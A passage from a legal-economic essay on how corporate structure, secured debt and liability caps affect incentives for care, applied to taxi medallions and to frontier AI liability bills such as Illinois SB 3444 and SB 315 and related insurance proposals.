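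This is worse than ordinary partition. Suppose that under existing law, victims of the thin company have a 50% chance of making the parent pay the other $900m for its own carelessness. An accident would then cost the group $550m on average. The precaution cuts its expected liability by $5.5m, so the group buys it and expects to pay $9.5m in total, which is $4.5m less than if it had stayed integrated.

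If lawmakers channel all liability to the thin company, the parent's exposure disappears. The group expects to lose no more than $100m in an accident, drops the precaution and now saves $12m by separating. Accidents become twice as likely, and victims collect $100m instead of $550m on average. Adding a cap of $500m would not change the result, because the thin company would run out of money before reaching it.

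### Secured debt and the limited seniority rule

Owners can also reduce A by pledging it to lenders. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, worked out how much of this the law should allow. They begin with New York, where most of the 12,000 taxis carried minimal insurance and many owners had borrowed so much against their medallions (operating permits worth about $275,000 each) that injured pedestrians found little to seize. Taxi and livery accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s, though the rise alone doesn't show that the borrowing made drivers less careful.

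In their example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and earns another $200. An accident does $1,000 of harm. Extra effort that the owner values at $18 would reduce its probability from 20% to 10%. How the owner finances the medallion decides whether that effort is worthwhile:

| Financing | Owner's loss in an accident | Saving from extra effort | Makes the effort? |
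|---|---|---|---|
| $300 loan, lender paid before victims | $200 | $20 | Yes |
| $300 loan, victims paid before lender | $167 | $16.70 | No |
| $300 loan, lender also liable for unpaid harm | $111 | $11.10 | No |
| $500 loan, lender paid before victims | Nothing | Nothing | No |

Giving victims priority over the lender makes the owner less careful. The lender might then lose money in an accident, so it charges 11% interest instead of none. This leaves the owner with less money if there is no accident, and so with less reason to prevent one. A lender that is liable for the accident charges even more, which makes the problem worse.

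But an owner who is free to borrow will take the full $500, spend the extra $200 and leave nothing for victims. Che and Spier therefore propose a limited seniority rule. Lenders would rank ahead of victims only up to the amount the business needs, here $300, and behind them for anything more. The owner then gains nothing by borrowing more than $300 and still has $200 at stake.

Courts would not have to set the limit exactly. Che and Spier show that a limit somewhat too low still leads to more care than ranking every lender behind the victims, and that one somewhat too high is still better than no limit. But victims collect less after an accident than they would if they were paid first. LoPucki was more concerned with compensation and would prefer to pay victims first.

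The result depends on lenders being unable to check how careful the owner is. Che and Spier say that if a lender could check accurately, making the lender liable for all the harm would produce the best level of care, because the lender could set loan terms that punish carelessness. They are sceptical of compulsory insurance for the same reason. A taxi insurer, for example, can't easily supervise how a company hires its drivers.

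They also object to making passive shareholders pay damages, as Hansmann and Kraakman proposed. Outside investors who might be liable would demand a larger share of the company, so the owner who runs it would have less to lose. This objection is reasonable for a small company whose manager needs outside money, but weak when a parent owns the whole company and can influence its safety decisions.

Che and Spier treat a parent that rents assets to its subsidiary like a secured lender, because it takes its property back before victims are paid. Their rule could therefore matter for an AI training company that depended on its parent for money, computers and the model itself. A court might let the parent recover the funding that the work required but rank any further claims for royalties or fees behind the victims' claims. Deciding how much funding a training company needed would be much harder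 than pricing a taxi medallion. A statutory cap would not stop an owner from using debt to leave victims unpaid. In the taxi example, an owner with a $200 cap could still borrow $500 and pay victims nothing.

### Current proposals for frontier AI

The Trump administration has mostly argued for keeping AI developers liable for harm. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that labs should not get "a blank check on liability" (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). He also said the labs were asking for an exemption. That was too broad, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked only for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI had gone further by supporting an Illinois bill to limit liability. The administration has since moved a little towards the developers. Its AI task force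 has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents (Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*). The proposal concerns action by regulators, not damages for injured people.

Under existing law, AI developers have neither a liability cap nor compulsory cover, which puts them in the first row of the cover table. Few precedents show whether the developer or the user pays when a model misbehaves, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the override were worded to cover ordinary tort claims, victims could lose a remedy without getting another.

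Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block models that threaten more than $1bn of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The $1bn figure is a threshold for government action, not a cap on what Anthropic would owe.

The bill that OpenAI supported, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, comes closest to a cap of zero. It covers harm that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1bn of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model acting on its own that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release, would owe nothing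 unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would not need insurance or a bond.

This creates an odd drop in liability. If a model's own cyberattack did $900m of property damage and hurt nobody, a careless developer could owe the full $900m, but at $1bn it would owe nothing. Taking the precaution in the running example would then not reduce the damages the developer owed, unless skipping it was reckless or broke the developer's own protocol. The bill would have removed the reason to put such work in a thin company, but only because the rich company would not have to pay for ordinary carelessness either.

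SB 3444 missed its deadline to leave committee, which the Senate had extended three times, and went back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July the governor signed a different law, SB 315, which requires developers to disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents and pay for independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first US state law to require such audits. Injured people cannot sue under SB 315 (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

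The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, proposes the opposite of SB 3444. Its model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, with no cap on damages. The bill would defeat two of the structures a developer might use, because a parent that trained a model would be liable even if a thin company or an independent firm deployed it.

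A parent company might still avoid liability by using a separate company to train its models. The bill covers companies that control the developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over its models, but exempts passive investors, lenders and licensors. A parent could perhaps supply the money and leave the training company's managers to run the tests, much as *Bestfoods* allows. To recover damages from the parent, victims would have to show that it had directed the training, or sue under some other law, which the bill leaves intact. The bill doesn't require insurance, so the training company could have almost no money to pay them. Requiring insurance would fix much of this problem.

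The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, also counts related companies together, more simply but for a different purpose. A developer becomes a "large frontier developer" based on its revenue and AI spending "together with its affiliates", so a training company with no customers could still have to publish a safety framework and pay for an audit. The bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.

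Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a system much closer to the nuclear one, in which a frontier developer would have limited, strict and exclusive liability for the most serious AI accidents and would have to insure it. Trout recommends the insurance partly because developers may be judgment-proof. Capping liability and channeling it to the developer both require this insurance, so the proposal would work badly if lawmakers adopted those two parts first and left the insurance for later.

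Private insurers may not be able to supply enough cover, and there are several ideas for finding the rest:

| Proposal | Who would pay |
|---|---|
| Mutual insurer | Frontier AI companies, through a shared fund |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, who lose their money if a specified disaster happens |
| Government-backed insurance | The government, at least in part |

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) argues for a mutual insurer that would also enforce safety standards and review incidents. Its members would have good reason to demand a parent company's guarantee from any thinly capitalized company that wanted to join, as the nuclear insurers did. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues for catastrophe bonds, which, like a mutual insurer, don't require a cap on the developer's liability.

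*Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a government-backed scheme similar to the Price-Anderson Act. Such a scheme could also pay victims without a cap, if the government kept the right to recover what it paid from the developer and the developer's controlling owners. If the government gave up that right, taxpayers would bear the cost of whatever harm it paid for, and the developer would have no more reason to prevent that harm than under a cap.
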